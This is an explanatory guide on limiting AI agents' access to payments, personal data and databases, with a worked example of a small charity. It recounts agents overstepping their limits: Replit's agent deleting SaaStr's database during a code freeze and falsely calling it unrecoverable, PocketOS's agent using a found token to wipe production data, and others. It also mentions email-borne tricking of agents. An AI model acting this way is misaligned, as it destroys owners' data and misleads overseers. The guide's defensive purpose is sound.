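4. A member of staff opens the request in the dashboard or on a phone and approves or denies it.
5. If they approve, Stripe issues the refund automatically.

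This gives even a very small organisation separation of duty. Stripe normally requires two people, but it treats an agent's key as separate from the account's owner, so an owner who works alone can approve the agent's requests. The person approving a request should check the actual payments, because the agent may have written the reason given for them.

Stripe's request expires after 14 days if nobody responds. At Checkout.com, another payment provider, it expires after a week, according to *Configure account rules*. Expiry may make a donor wait, but it is better than Fimo's rule for website edits, which lets the agent go ahead if nobody responds.

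Default settings can weaken approval checks. Mercury's *Navigating approvals*, a guide for business banking customers, explains that an approver who requests a payment counts as having approved it unless the owner turns on separation of duties. A payment with no department tag also skips the department head's approval, so anyone who prepares payments could avoid that check by leaving out the tag.

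### How much can a limited agent lose?

The alternative is to let the agent issue small refunds by itself and hold only the larger ones. Suppose a shop sets a limit of $40 per refund and 25 refunds a day. The most the agent can refund in a day is:

**$40 × 25 = $1,000**

If nobody notices a fault for three days, such as over a long weekend, the loss can reach $3,000. This holds whether the agent misread the policy, the software failed or a fraudster deceived the agent. The shop can know the worst case without estimating how likely each cause is.

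But these two limits don't stop the agent from refunding a large payment in pieces. Suppose a customer wants $400 back for an order that doesn't qualify, and persuades the agent to send ten refunds of $40. Stripe allows several refunds on one payment, each refund is within the $40 limit, and ten is below the limit of 25, so all ten go through.

To stop this, the shop needs a running total for each customer, for example $40 in any 30 days. The first $40 goes out, and the second refund waits for a person. A running total doesn't replace the daily limit, because the two catch different failures:

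| Limit | Ten $40 refunds to one customer | A $40 refund to each of 100 customers in one day |
|---|---|---|
| $40 per refund | All go through, $400 | All go through, $4,000 |
| 25 refunds a day | All go through, $400 | Stops at $1,000 |
| $40 per customer in 30 days | Stops at $40 | All go through, $4,000 |

Mercury can keep a similar running total of what each team member sends in a day, and require approval for further payments once the total passes a set maximum. A daily maximum of $200 would stop the split refund halfway, but a maximum of $1,000 would let it through. A total for each customer can also fail if someone uses several names or email addresses. Allowing only one automatic refund per payment avoids that problem, because the provider gives every payment its own number.

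The shop also has to combine its limits correctly. Stripe allows only one active rule per action, and the owner can join its conditions with "and" or "or". The rule should require approval if a refund is over $40 *or* the agent has already made 25 that day. With "and", a $400 refund would go through without approval if the agent had made fewer than 25 that day. Stripe's example conditions cover the amount, who is acting and the number of requests, but not a total per customer. A developer may have to add that check in a small program between the agent and Stripe that holds the key.

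A limit of 25 refunds a day is also far too high for the charity, which might make one a month. A limit far above the normal number saves no work and makes a fault more expensive. With a limit of one a day, a fault that went unnoticed for three days would cost at most $120.

### What has happened with refund agents?

Companies already sell agents that give refunds by themselves. Fin advertises that its agent can check an order, apply the refund policy and issue the refund through Stripe in one conversation, with no human involved. Evidence about how often such agents make mistakes is much harder to find, and a lot of it is second-hand.

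Wensky's *AI for refund requests in 2026* repeats two stories from Reddit. In the first, a customer asked a developer's agent to refund one month's subscription, $59, and it refunded a whole year, $708. The developer shut the system down. A limit of $100 per refund would have prevented the error. In the second, a shop owner says an agent handles more than 4,000 refunds a month, with costs down 43% and waiting times down from days to under a minute. Neither story comes with records that an outsider could check. The article is on the website of eesel, which sells a refund agent and recommends that a person approve each refund.

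Some developers are planning to remove that approval. A post on Shopify's developer forum, *What guardrails are truly essential for safe autonomous refunds*, proposes automatic refunds of up to $200, a pause after a run of errors, and a record of every action. It includes no daily limit and no cap on the total per customer. The pause wouldn't catch a refund split into ten payments, because each payment would succeed.

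The best-documented case is Anthropic's own shop, where the vending machine agent was used earlier. *Project Vend* (2025) reports that Anthropic added an AI chief executive, partly to stop the shopkeeper agent from giving too much away. Discounts then fell by about 80%, but the chief executive tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, which cost the shop the whole price instead of part of it. It also approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it denied them.

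Anthropic points out that both agents used the same model and shared many weaknesses. A second agent is therefore a poor substitute for a person who releases payments. The case also shows that a limit has to cover every way of giving money away. Stripe's default rules for agents hold refunds but not credit notes or additions to a customer's balance. The charity can set the permissions for both to None, or add rules for them.

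### Should a person approve every refund?

Some people want a person to approve every refund because mistakes cost money and are hard to reverse. Others would let an agent issue small refunds so that customers don't wait a day or two for someone to approve $20. The right choice depends mostly on how many refunds there are.

Suppose a reviewer takes one minute to check a refund, at a cost of $1, and catches half of the mistakes. For $40 refunds, checking every one saves money only if more than 5% are wrong (0.05 × 0.5 × $40 = $1). If a shop makes 4,000 such refunds a month and 1% are wrong, checking them all costs $4,000 and prevents $800 of losses. The shop would do better to set tight limits on the agent's refunds and check a sample.

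The charity would spend about $12 a year checking one refund a month. It has almost nothing to gain from delegation, so it should keep the approval step.

But the error rate may not stay at 1%, because customers may learn that the agent pays $40 to anyone who complains, and tell each other. One Wall Street Journal reporter sent more than 140 messages before the agent gave in. So the shop has to keep checking a sample.

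Airwallex's rule concerns code, so it isn't a reason to forbid small automatic refunds. A $40 limit caps the loss from one bad refund, but a fault in payment code can affect every customer before anyone notices. A company could reasonably review all its payment code and still let an agent refund $20.

### Who authorised the payment?

The charity's ticket shop may also have to deal with other people's agents. When a supporter's agent buys a ticket, the shop needs to know that the supporter agreed to it. Card payments normally rely on a person clicking "buy", and new standards are meant to replace that click with a signed record.

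Google launched the Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, in September 2025 with support from more than 60 firms. It uses mandates, digitally signed records that reveal any later change. PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce* describes the original sequence for a buyer who is present. An intent mandate records what the buyer asked for, a cart mandate records approval of the final basket, and a third mandate covers the payment. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* has a mandate for the checkout and a linked one for the payment, each with a receipt, and explains how to use them as evidence in a dispute.

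In April 2026 Google gave the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that is developing shared standards for agents. A new version also covers purchases made when the buyer is absent (Nawrocki, 2026, *Google Donates Its Agentic Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*). For example, a buyer could tell an agent in advance to buy concert tickets as soon as they go on sale. The FIDO Alliance (2026) announced that Mastercard had contributed a compatible standard called Verifiable Intent.

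The shop also needs to see the limits on the agent's task. Fortune (2026) lists five requirements for holding someone accountable: a link between the user's account, the agent and the task; limits for that task; a way to connect the records across the whole transaction; a check before each action; and records that show tampering. If a limit stays inside the agent provider's own system, the shop can't check whether a purchase breaks it.

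Even a perfect record cannot settle some disputes. Suppose a supporter wants two seats for a Saturday evening concert, and the agent buys two for the afternoon. The supporter authorised the agent to spend the money, and the charity delivered what the agent ordered. Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, argues that a signature can prove what the buyer authorised but not that the agent understood it. No rule yet settles whether the buyer, the agent's provider, the shop or the payment company should bear the loss.

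Wagman suggests assigning the loss to whichever party could have prevented it most cheaply. Card companies did something similar by making businesses that hadn't adopted chip technology pay for certain kinds of fraud. But the parties who write the standards have little reason to volunteer to pay. For now, OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet, launched in November 2026, asks the user to approve every purchase. Wagman expects that safeguard to disappear because it defeats the purpose of having an agent.

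The law is clearer about what a business's own agent promises to customers. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after buying a full-price ticket. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements and ordered the airline to pay 812 Canadian dollars, as PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) recounts. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* explains that under US agency law, a business may be bound by what it leads customers to believe its agent can do, even if it never gave the agent that power.

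Even if the charity requires a person to approve every refund, it could therefore still owe one that its agent had promised. Until someone approves the refund, the agent should tell the donor only that staff are considering the request.

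## What access to databases and personal data does an agent need?

Only two of the eight requests in the charity's ordinary month involve looking at people's records. The refund requires one donor's payments, and the export requires the supporter list. The agent needs no personal data for the opening hours, the ticket price, the phone menu, the date library or the donation form. To add a column to the supporter table, it needs the schema, which describes the database's tables, the columns in each, the kind of value each column accepts and the links between tables.

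An agent often needs only the database schema to repair a fault in how the site handles data. Suppose the donation form fails for a supporter with a 34-letter surname. The schema shows that the surname column holds at most 30 characters, and the agent can reproduce the fault with any made-up 34-letter surname, without knowing who complained.

Other faults come from the records themselves. If a newsletter greets 40 people as "Dear ," the schema may show only that the first-name column can be empty. The agent then needs to know how many rows lack a first name, and perhaps why, but it doesn't need the 40 people's addresses or gifts.

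### What can replace live records?

The charity can give the agent one of several substitutes. They run here from the least exposure to the most, with live access last for comparison:

| What the agent gets | What it is good for | What it still reveals |
|---|---|---|
| The schema only | Most code repairs, and writing a migration | What kinds of data the charity holds |
| Invented records that fit the schema | Running tests | Nothing about real people, if nobody based them on real records |
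| A masked copy, with names and contact details replaced | Finding faults caused by messy data, and rehearsing a migration | Gifts, dates and habits, which can identify somebody |
| A read-only view of certain rows or columns | Answering a specific question, such as which receipts failed to send | True facts about everyone in the view |
| Live access | Very little ordinary maintenance | Everything the credential can reach |

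Even a schema can be sensitive. A column called "health notes" shows that the charity records supporters' health, and a list of permitted values may include staff names. The developer should read the schema once before giving it to an agent.

Invented records are usually too tidy. A real supporter table might have two email addresses in one field, or a joining date typed as "spring 2019". The developer can add oddities like these to the invented records as they turn up, without copying the supporter's other details.

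People can still be identified from masked data. Suppose the masked copy keeps postcodes and gift amounts, and a local newspaper has reported that a retired dentist gave the charity $25,000. Anyone who finds that gift in the data can see every other gift the dentist made. Staff notes are a greater risk because they can contain names that a masking program misses.

A masked copy also usually remains personal data in law. Europrivacy reports that, under guidelines from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, data stays personal if somebody can link it back to an individual. Mondaq's *Privacy Corner* (2026) explains that, under draft guidelines the EDPB published in July 2026, if the charity can re-identify people in a dataset, the data is also personal for a supplier that handles it on the charity's instructions. Under that draft, masking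 the supporter table before sending it to an AI provider would reduce the harm from a leak but wouldn't take the data outside data protection law.

Even a view that shows only totals or averages can reveal one person's data. For example, if 20 donors in a village gave an average of $50, or $1,000 in all, and one donor leaves, the average for the other 19 might be $40, or $760 in all. Anyone who saw both averages can work out that the departed donor gave $240.

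Often the best substitute for giving an agent a whole set of records is to let it ask a narrow question about them. AEPD's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), a guide from Spain's data protection authority, gives the example of checking whether an employee is on an event's guest list. An agent could download the list and see every guest, or it could ask the organiser about that one person. The charity's developer could write a small program that takes an email address and returns only whether it belongs to a supporter.

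### Reading, exporting, changing and deleting

Databases such as PostgreSQL have separate permissions for reading, adding, changing and deleting rows, and an owner can limit reading to certain columns. They have no separate permission for exporting, because anyone who can read a row can copy it. The charity has to control exports in other ways, such as limiting how many rows a query returns and where the agent's software can send data.

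As with refunds, the charity needs a daily limit on total rows, because an agent limited to 20 rows per query could still copy a table of 4,200 supporters in 210 queries. AEPD recommends automatic cut-offs that stop an agent when it reads or sends data in bulk, and controls that require a person to take a deliberate step before a mass transfer.

Permission to change records can be as destructive as permission to delete them, though deletion attracts the most attention because agents have erased live databases. An agent that can't delete supporters' records can still replace every email address with a blank. It could also assign addresses to the wrong people, which staff might take longer to notice than an empty table. AEPD lists edits to sensitive data and permanent deletion among the actions for which organisations should consider human approval.

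To maintain the software, the charity's agent does not need to read, export, change or delete records in the live supporter table. If staff want help answering donors, the agent can have narrow read access, while a person carries out exports, changes and deletions.

### How read-only access leaves copies behind

An agent's model usually runs on another company's computers. When the agent queries the supporter table, its software sends the results to the model for the next step. Reading a record therefore discloses it to that company, even if the agent never sends an email or changes a row. A good contract can limit how long the company keeps the data and how it may use it, but the charity can't undo the disclosure.

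The same record can end up in several other places:

- **The session log.** A log that helps the charity find out who requested a change may also contain the supporter records the agent read along the way.
- **The agent's memory.** Some agents save facts for later sessions, so a supporter's details can reappear during an unrelated task.
- **Error reports.** If someone signs up twice, the database may reject the second entry with a message that quotes their email address. The site may pass that message to an outside error-tracking service, and an agent that investigates the fault will then read it.
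- **The code repository.** An agent may copy a real record into a test to reproduce a fault. Deleting the test later doesn't remove it from the repository's saved versions.

AEPD warns that when one model does many jobs, its logs can gather information about people from all those jobs in one place, and that the potential impact is greater when an outside company runs the model. But an organisation needs logs to reconstruct what an agent did. Its guide suggests that the model service should record only each request's origin and type, while the organisation keeps the contents in a separate log for each purpose.

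These copies also make it harder to honour people's rights over their data. If a supporter asks the charity to erase their data, it can easily delete the row, but the details may remain in a log, an agent's memory and a test file. AEPD says organisations have to design an agent's memory and logs so that people can still exercise their rights to see, correct and erase their data.

Mistakes saved in an agent's memory can also do harm. If an agent misreads a note about a supporter's late husband and remembers the supporter as dead, every later session may leave her out of mailings. ICO's *Data protection and privacy risks* reports similar concerns from people the British regulator consulted, who expected wrong information in an agent's memory to affect many decisions.

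The charity can prevent most of these copies by not giving the agent access to live records. The developer can set the site to remove values such as email addresses from each error report before sending it.

### Adding a column to the supporter table

A migration shows how little access an agent needs for a change to live data. Suppose the charity wants a new column that records whether each of its 4,200 supporters accepts letters. An older column already holds each person's contact preference, so the migration has to create the new column and fill it from the old one. The agent and the developer could divide the work like this:

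1. **The agent writes the migration from the schema.** It sets the new column to "yes" where the old one contains "post" or "both", and to "no" where it contains "email". It leaves the rest blank. It also writes the steps for undoing the change.
2. **The agent tests it on invented records.** Everything works.
3. **The agent tests it on a masked copy.** The developer makes the copy and lets the agent see only counts. The test shows 1,260 "yes", 2,600 "no" and 340 blanks. A count of the old values explains 40 of those blanks: they contain "letter", an option the charity dropped years ago. The agent adds that value to the rule, and the result becomes 1,300 "yes", 2,600 "no" and 300 blanks.
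4. **The developer reads the migration and backs up the live database.** The developer also restores the backup to a spare copy, since an untested backup may not work.
5. **The developer runs the migration and compares the counts.** Ten people have joined since the copy was made, so the total should be 4,210. A result of 1,304, 2,605 and 301 is plausible, but 4,210 "yes" would be a reason to stop.
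6. **The developer checks individual records.** Counts can match even if the migration has given the right number of answers to the wrong people, so the developer looks at a few supporters with each old value.

The fifth step is safest inside a transaction, a group of database changes that the developer can cancel before making them permanent. On PostgreSQL, one transaction can cover both adding the new column and filling it. MySQL, which many WordPress sites use, makes structural changes permanent immediately, so the developer should add the empty column first and fill it in a separate transaction.

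Undoing the migration becomes less reliable after the transaction ends. Removing the new column then also erases any preferences supporters have entered in it, as happened with the added table in Waghmare and Sufi's test.

If the migration also deleted the old column, the undo steps can recreate the column but can't recover all its contents, because supporters who chose "post" and supporters who chose "both" now have the same "yes". The developer should therefore keep the old column for a few months and delete it in a later migration.

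Restoring the backup would bring back the old column but lose any sign-ups made since the backup. It would also bring back the records of anyone who had since asked the charity to erase their data, so the developer would have to delete those records again. If the charity has already used the new column for a mailing, restoring the backup can't undo the letters sent to people who didn't want them.

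### What does data protection law require?

If the charity operates in the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to its supporter table. Britain has a very similar version. Four articles of the GDPR directly affect what an agent should be able to access.

Article 5's data minimisation principle, as quoted by the ICO, requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purpose. The regulator adds that an organisation shouldn't give an agent access to information just because it might be useful later. An agent that repairs the phone menu doesn't need supporters' names, so a credential that gives it access to them is hard to justify.

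The principle also applies to each step of a job. In an example from AEPD, an agent that checks the spelling of an email doesn't need the recipient's name. To send the email, it needs the name but doesn't need to analyse the message.

Article 25 requires data protection by design and by default, so the charity has to consider data protection when it chooses and sets up an agent. Starting with every permission off, as Stripe's restricted keys do, is a practical way to meet the "by default" part.

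Article 32 of the GDPR requires security appropriate to the risk. For agents, Spain's data protection authority (AEPD) recommends least privilege, including measures such as expiring credentials and human approval before an agent gains more access.

Article 33 of the GDPR requires an organisation to notify its regulator of a personal data breach within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk (GDPR.eu, *Notification of a personal data breach to the supervisory authority*). A supplier that handles the data must tell the organisation about a breach without undue delay. British law has the same 72-hour limit (*Notification of a personal data breach to the Commissioner*).

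Thomas Helbing's *Personal Data Breach (Data Breach)*, a lawyer's guide, explains that the legal definition of a breach covers security failures that destroy, lose or alter personal data, as well as those that leak it. An agent that corrupts the supporter table could therefore cause a breach even if no outsider sees a record. If the risk to people is high, the organisation must inform them as well as the regulator.

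A small organisation may struggle to meet the deadline. The charity's developer works on Tuesdays and Thursdays, so if staff discover a leak on Thursday evening, the deadline may pass before the developer returns. Somebody else needs to know how to switch off the agent's credential, find its logs and contact the regulator. The first report doesn't have to be complete. The Greek authority HDPA's *Notification of data breaches* lists what it should contain, including the kinds of people affected, the cause and the likely consequences.

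The EU may relax this rule. In October 2026 its member states backed a proposal to make organisations report only breaches likely to create a high risk, and to give them 96 hours to do so, according to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026). The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reported that the European Parliament still had to agree its own position before negotiations could begin. The 72-hour limit therefore still applies.

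### What have regulators said about agents?

Regulators began publishing about AI agents in late 2025. Egemenoglu's *Approaches Of Turkish And International Authorities To Agentic AI* (2026) lists a report from the European Data Protection Supervisor in November 2025, followed by texts from the British, Spanish and Turkish authorities between January and March 2026. The Turkish authority warned that an agent may bring in datasets that nobody foresaw when the task began.

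According to the ICO's summary, the British report gives agents "connected to databases not needed for their tasks" as an example of poor implementation. However, the ICO's *Next steps* describes the report as early thinking, not guidance.

Some of the people the ICO consulted wanted agents to have broad access from the start, because more context helps them perform better. Others preferred to expand access gradually as a system proves reliable. The first group's argument is reasonable for assistants that deal with supporters, since an agent can't answer questions about a donor's history without seeing it. The argument is much weaker for maintenance, because supporters' names don't help an agent work out why a menu won't open.

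The Spanish guide also includes a minimum rule from computer security about combining powers. An agent shouldn't do all three of the following without human supervision: process material from untrusted sources, access sensitive data and act automatically. The charity would break this rule if it let an agent read incoming emails, look up supporters and send replies by itself. A stranger could write an email that tricks the agent into replying with somebody else's details.

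In October 2026 the ICO opened a call for evidence on agents and said that their autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance". It suggested that organisations register each agent with an owner, a purpose and a set of permissions, according to Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026). It also suggested that whoever decides on permissions and access may be legally responsible for the processing. The charity therefore can't assume that the agent's vendor will be responsible if the charity gives a credential too much access.

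Detailed rules are still on the way, and British guidance is due in spring 2027, according to Malcolm's (2026) *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers*. Ireland's regulator had dealt with five organisations launching agents and found a continuing lack of clarity about how the AI processes personal data, according to ITPro's *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements*. In November 2026 an international assembly of privacy regulators adopted a resolution stressing existing data protection duties and human supervision, according to LSDI's *IA agentica, la GPA richiama la supervisione umana*.

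### Civio keeps donor data away from AI companies

Civio, a nonprofit newsroom in Madrid, has gone further than these texts require. It gets about half its revenue from more than 2,300 small donors and is building an agent called TobIAs to help staff manage them. De Vega explains in *Civio is building an AI agent for donor management* that Civio decided early in the project never to let donor data leave its office.

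Civio bought a Mac Studio with 64 GB of memory and runs Gemma 4, an open model from Google, on it so that donor data doesn't go to an outside AI service. One reason was the GDPR. The other was that donors had trusted Civio with their names, addresses, bank details and giving histories, and staff weren't comfortable sending these to another company, however reputable.

The decision made the work harder, because the strongest models run in the cloud. In the first tests, the head of technology let the model explore the donor database freely. The model mixed things up, returned wrong figures and was slow to answer simple questions. Civio then replaced free access with approved routines, such as one that looks up a person's payments and another that finds failed charges. TobIAs can use these routines but can't browse the database.

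A stronger model might have handled free access better, but the routines would still be worth having because they limit what the agent can read, whichever model Civio uses, and let staff know in advance what it can do.

After four months, TobIAs was still in testing. Civio was starting to explore letting it process cancellations and update bank details, with a staff member confirming each change. De Vega gives no error rates or total cost. De Vega says the biggest surprise was how hard it was to write down 14 years of informal knowledge in a form the agent could follow.

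"Never leave our office" also seems too strong. Civio's payment data is in Stripe and its email data is in Mailchimp, both outside services. Staff use TobIAs through Slack, another outside service, so a donor's details may leave the office when the agent posts an answer there. Civio tests the agent in shared channels so that colleagues can monitor it, but more people may then see a donor's details than need them. The local model provides the narrower protection of keeping the data away from AI companies.

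The charity doesn't need to buy a computer for its maintenance agent. If that agent can read only the schema and invented records, it can use a strong outside model without sending supporters' data anywhere. Civio's arrangement is more relevant if the charity later wants help with donors' questions, which requires real records. The charity should then set up a second agent with its own credential and a few approved routines, so that the first agent, which edits the website, still can't read the supporter table.

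## What stops an agent from acting outside its tier?

The charity could keep its website agent out of the supporter table by writing "never open the supporter table" in the agent's instruction file, or by giving the agent a database account without permission to open the table. The agent may misread the instruction, lose track of it in a long session or override it because something else seems more urgent. The restricted account is a technical limit, so the database rejects the request whatever the agent decides.

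Dodds (2026), in *AI agent guardrails for your team, without killing autonomy*, calls a rule like "Always ask before closing issues" a request, "not a guardrail". In Dodds's example, an agent sorts a software project's bug reports overnight. After two good weeks, one malformed report leads it to treat a whole backlog as duplicates and close 140 reports. Dodds, whose post promotes a product for enforcing limits, would have the agent call a small program that closes at most five reports per run, which would limit the damage from a mistake but not prevent one.

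A program's warning is an instruction that an agent can ignore. Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, notes that database tools often block a dangerous command with a message that names the option for forcing it through. An agent trying to finish its task may add that option. Madden, who works for the database software company Prisma, cites a case in which a request about one field ended with 87 tables deleted because a settings file pointed at the live database and the tool didn't check for this.

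### Seven technical limits

Each of these limits stops a different kind of mistake:

| Limit | How the charity could use it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Separate identity | The agent has its own accounts, so the developer can narrow them or switch them off without locking anybody else out | Harm within those accounts' rights |
| Short-lived credentials | The key for the menu repair expires after an hour, so a forgotten copy is useless the next day | Harm within the hour |
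| Permitted-operation list | The agent can call "change opening hours" but has no operation for deleting a page | Misuse of an operation on the list |
| Isolated workspace | The agent works on a copy of the code in a temporary environment, away from the developer's other files | Anything it can reach through a connection that the developer leaves open |
| Protected branch | The repository refuses direct changes to the main copy, and refuses merges until the tests pass | Faults that the tests miss |
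| Database role | The agent's database account can read the schema but no supporter's record | A broader database password stored somewhere else |
| Backups out of reach | A separate account, whose credential the agent never sees, keeps a daily copy | Leaks, and changes since the last copy |

Backups can let the charity recover from an agent's mistakes, though they don't prevent them. They need a separate credential because an agent that can delete the database can often delete the copies stored beside it. Madden mentions an agent that erased a database on Amazon's cloud along with its snapshots.

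### An agent that never holds the key

ZenBusiness, which helps people set up small companies, lets an agent merge updates to its software libraries overnight while nobody watches. The updates arrive as pull requests from Dependabot, a GitHub service that proposes new versions of the libraries a project uses. ZenBusiness' *Toss the Keys & Don't Watch the Catch* describes how the system handles them:

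1. An ordinary program with fixed rules finds all the open Dependabot pull requests. It drops any from repositories that haven't joined the scheme, any that exceed the size of update the repository allows, and any that conflict with other changes.
2. The program starts one agent session for each repository and passes on only the pull requests that remain.
3. The agent studies a read-only copy of the code and judges whether the repository's tests would catch a fault in the part that the update affects.
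4. If the update looks safe, the agent asks to merge it. The request leaves the workspace without a credential, and a server outside adds the GitHub token.
5. If not, the agent posts an explanation and a label. The program skips that pull request every night until a person removes the label.

Because the token never enters the workspace, the agent can't copy it into a log, use it in its own commands or send it to a stranger. The token allows direct changes to code, but the agent's list of operations covers only tasks such as approving, merging, labelling and commenting on pull requests. The list matters as much as hiding the token, because if it included an operation for changing code, the server would add the token to that request too.

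The first step is the strongest part of the design because an agent can't be talked into merging a pull request it never receives. ZenBusiness keeps most large updates away from the agent this way.

The design is weaker where a repository allows through major updates, which are new versions that may break existing code. ZenBusiness wants the agent to investigate these updates but never merge them. It relies on two written instructions, one where the agent makes its recommendation and another just before it merges. The agent that is supposed to follow them is also able to merge, and ZenBusiness calls prose "the weak material". A fixed check in the server that adds the token could block the merge of any major update, whatever the agent concluded.

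The agent also checks for itself whether the required tests have passed. Protecting the branch would make GitHub check this too, and block the merge if any required test hadn't passed.

### Replit and SaaStr, July 2025

A Replit agent building an app for SaaStr, a community for software companies, erased a live database during a code freeze. According to SaaStr, the database held 1,206 records of executives and almost as many company profiles. SaaStr's founder, Jason Lemkin, had told the agent eleven times in capital letters to leave things alone, but it ran destructive commands when some database queries came back empty.

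The agent wasn't limited to a separate test database, because Replit used one database for both development and live data. SaaStr hadn't realised this. With a test database and a credential that worked only there, the same commands would have destroyed nothing of value. Bytebase, which sells database tools, points out that the freeze was only an instruction, and SaaStr says Replit offered no way to enforce one.

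The agent falsely reported that the data was unrecoverable, which SaaStr attributes partly to the agent's lack of access to Replit's internal documentation. Lemkin, who restored the data by hand, told Fortune (2025) that next time he would challenge such a statement. The charity's developer should write down how to restore a backup before anyone needs to, so that nobody has to ask the agent.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the deletion "should never be possible" and within days began separating development databases from live ones. According to Replit's documentation, the agent can no longer modify the live database and reads its data from a read-only copy. Changes to the database's structure reach the live database only when the user publishes the app and approves them.

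This would have prevented SaaStr's loss, but some gaps remain. The agent can still read personal data in the read-only copy. If a user publishes a renamed column without confirming that it is a rename, Replit drops the column's data. The protection covers only databases Replit manages, so an app that stores its data with another company needs its own limits.

### Amazon's Kiro, December 2025

Amazon and the Financial Times disagree about what caused an interruption at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. In *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, the newspaper cited four people who said engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, change a system that customers use. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. The Japanese technology site @IT says the original task was to fix a minor bug. According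 to PC Gamer's *Reports claim an AWS outage last year was caused by an AI*, a senior AWS employee said there had been at least two such outages and that the engineers had let the agent work "without intervention".

In its reply, Amazon blamed user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and not AI. It said the event affected only Cost Explorer, a tool that shows customers what they spend, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customers had contacted it about the interruption. It called the report of a second outage "entirely false". A spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro asks for authorisation before every action by default, and that the engineer was using a role with broader permissions than expected. (A role is a set of permissions that a person or program takes on.)

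Amazon is right that a person or an ordinary script could have done the same damage with that role. But it didn't say in its reply whether Kiro deleted the environment, and a person fixing a small bug would probably have tried something less drastic first. The agent's judgement and the broad role could both have contributed.

Both accounts suggest that Kiro lacked a separate identity with narrow rights. If it had worked under its own role, without permission to delete the environment, its plan would have failed at the first step. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access and added other safeguards.

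A technical limit may not protect the charity if someone has set it wrongly. The developer should test each limit by using the agent's own credential to attempt something forbidden, such as deleting a spare page or reading an invented supporter's record.

### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings and payments. On 24 April 2026, its coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, ran into a credential mismatch during a routine job in the staging environment. The agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at the hosting company Railway. It looked for a key, found a Railway token in an unrelated file and sent a single request, which deleted the live database and the backups stored with it in nine seconds. The company's founder describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed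 in Writing* (Crane).

The agent had instructions from Cursor and in PocketOS's project rules not to take destructive actions. It later listed the ones it had broken, which shows that the rules were available to it. The list is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a model can write a plausible explanation afterwards.

#### Which credential did the agent use?

Reports differ on how the agent got access. Smith's *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (2026) says the agent found an AWS key and then looked for the backups. Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) says PocketOS had given the agent access to Railway through a key.

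Neither version fits the accounts of the two companies involved. Crane says the agent found a Railway token that PocketOS had created for adding and removing web domains. In Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab also says the agent found a Railway token on the user's machine. PocketOS and Railway disagree about much else, so their agreement on this point is good evidence.

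If PocketOS had granted the key on purpose, a permissions review might have prevented the loss, because the reviewer could have noticed that the key was too broad. But the agent found the key by itself, so a list of the permissions PocketOS had given it would have looked safe.

#### Which limits were missing?

An isolated workspace would have kept the file with the token out of the agent's reach. A narrower token would have limited what the agent could do after finding it. Crane says every Railway token could do everything. Abdelwahab says Railway did offer tokens limited to a single workspace or project, but concedes that the token creation process didn't make the choice obvious and led users towards the broadest kind.

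Even those narrower tokens may not have been enough. Abdelwahab describes them as restricting where a token works but not which operations it allows, so a token for managing the live project's domains might still have been able to delete that project's storage. Crane reasonably demands tokens that owners can limit by operation.

Railway also let software delete a volume without any delay. Someone who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to change their mind, but a request through its API, the interface for other software, took effect at once. Agents mostly use the API, so they didn't have this protection. Another customer had lost a volume on 13 April, eleven days before PocketOS did. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee told that customer that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard. Tom's Hardware reported that Railway extended the delay to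 its API after the PocketOS incident.

PocketOS first restored a three-month-old backup. Crane spent a day helping rental companies rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails while customers were arriving to collect cars. Railway later recovered the missing data from its off-site disaster backups, which the agent's request hadn't destroyed.

Other customers can't count on the same recovery. One customer who had deleted data from inside a database asked for similar help. Railway replied in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup* that the cases were "two very different scenarios", since its safeguard covers deleted volumes. The charity should keep its own backup with a different company.

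### A live database mistaken for a test one, July 2026

On 28 July 2026 a developer lost the contents of a personal website after giving Claude Opus 5 access to the site's live database, according to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026). *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026) reports that the developer had let the agent run commands by itself and repair problems in the database's structure, and that the agent used Prisma's "migrate diff" command, which compares two versions of that structure.

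To make the comparison, Prisma used a disposable shadow database, which it wiped at the start of each run without asking for confirmation. The agent gave Prisma the live database's address for the shadow database, so Prisma emptied all 22 tables and began to rebuild them from outdated migrations. The site lost its users, reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools. Two tables disappeared because the old migrations didn't include them. The agent reported the damage and said it was at fault, and the developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content.

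If the database role had lacked permission to delete tables, the database would have rejected Prisma's attempt to wipe it, and the agent would have seen an error. A list of permitted commands might not have helped, because "diff" sounds read-only and whoever wrote the list could easily have allowed it.

Madden acknowledges that Prisma's documentation could only warn users against entering the same address twice. Prisma 8, the new version, needs no shadow database because it compares recorded versions of the structure without connecting to a database. It also labels each live database with the current version of its structure and will not run a migration written for a different version. This check protects people as well as agents from using the wrong address.

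But Madden concedes that no tool can stop a program that holds the database credentials from connecting directly and running any command those credentials allow. Prisma plans a service that runs migrations remotely, so that neither the developer nor the agent needs a credential that can change the live database. Like ZenBusiness's server, the service would keep that credential away from the agent.

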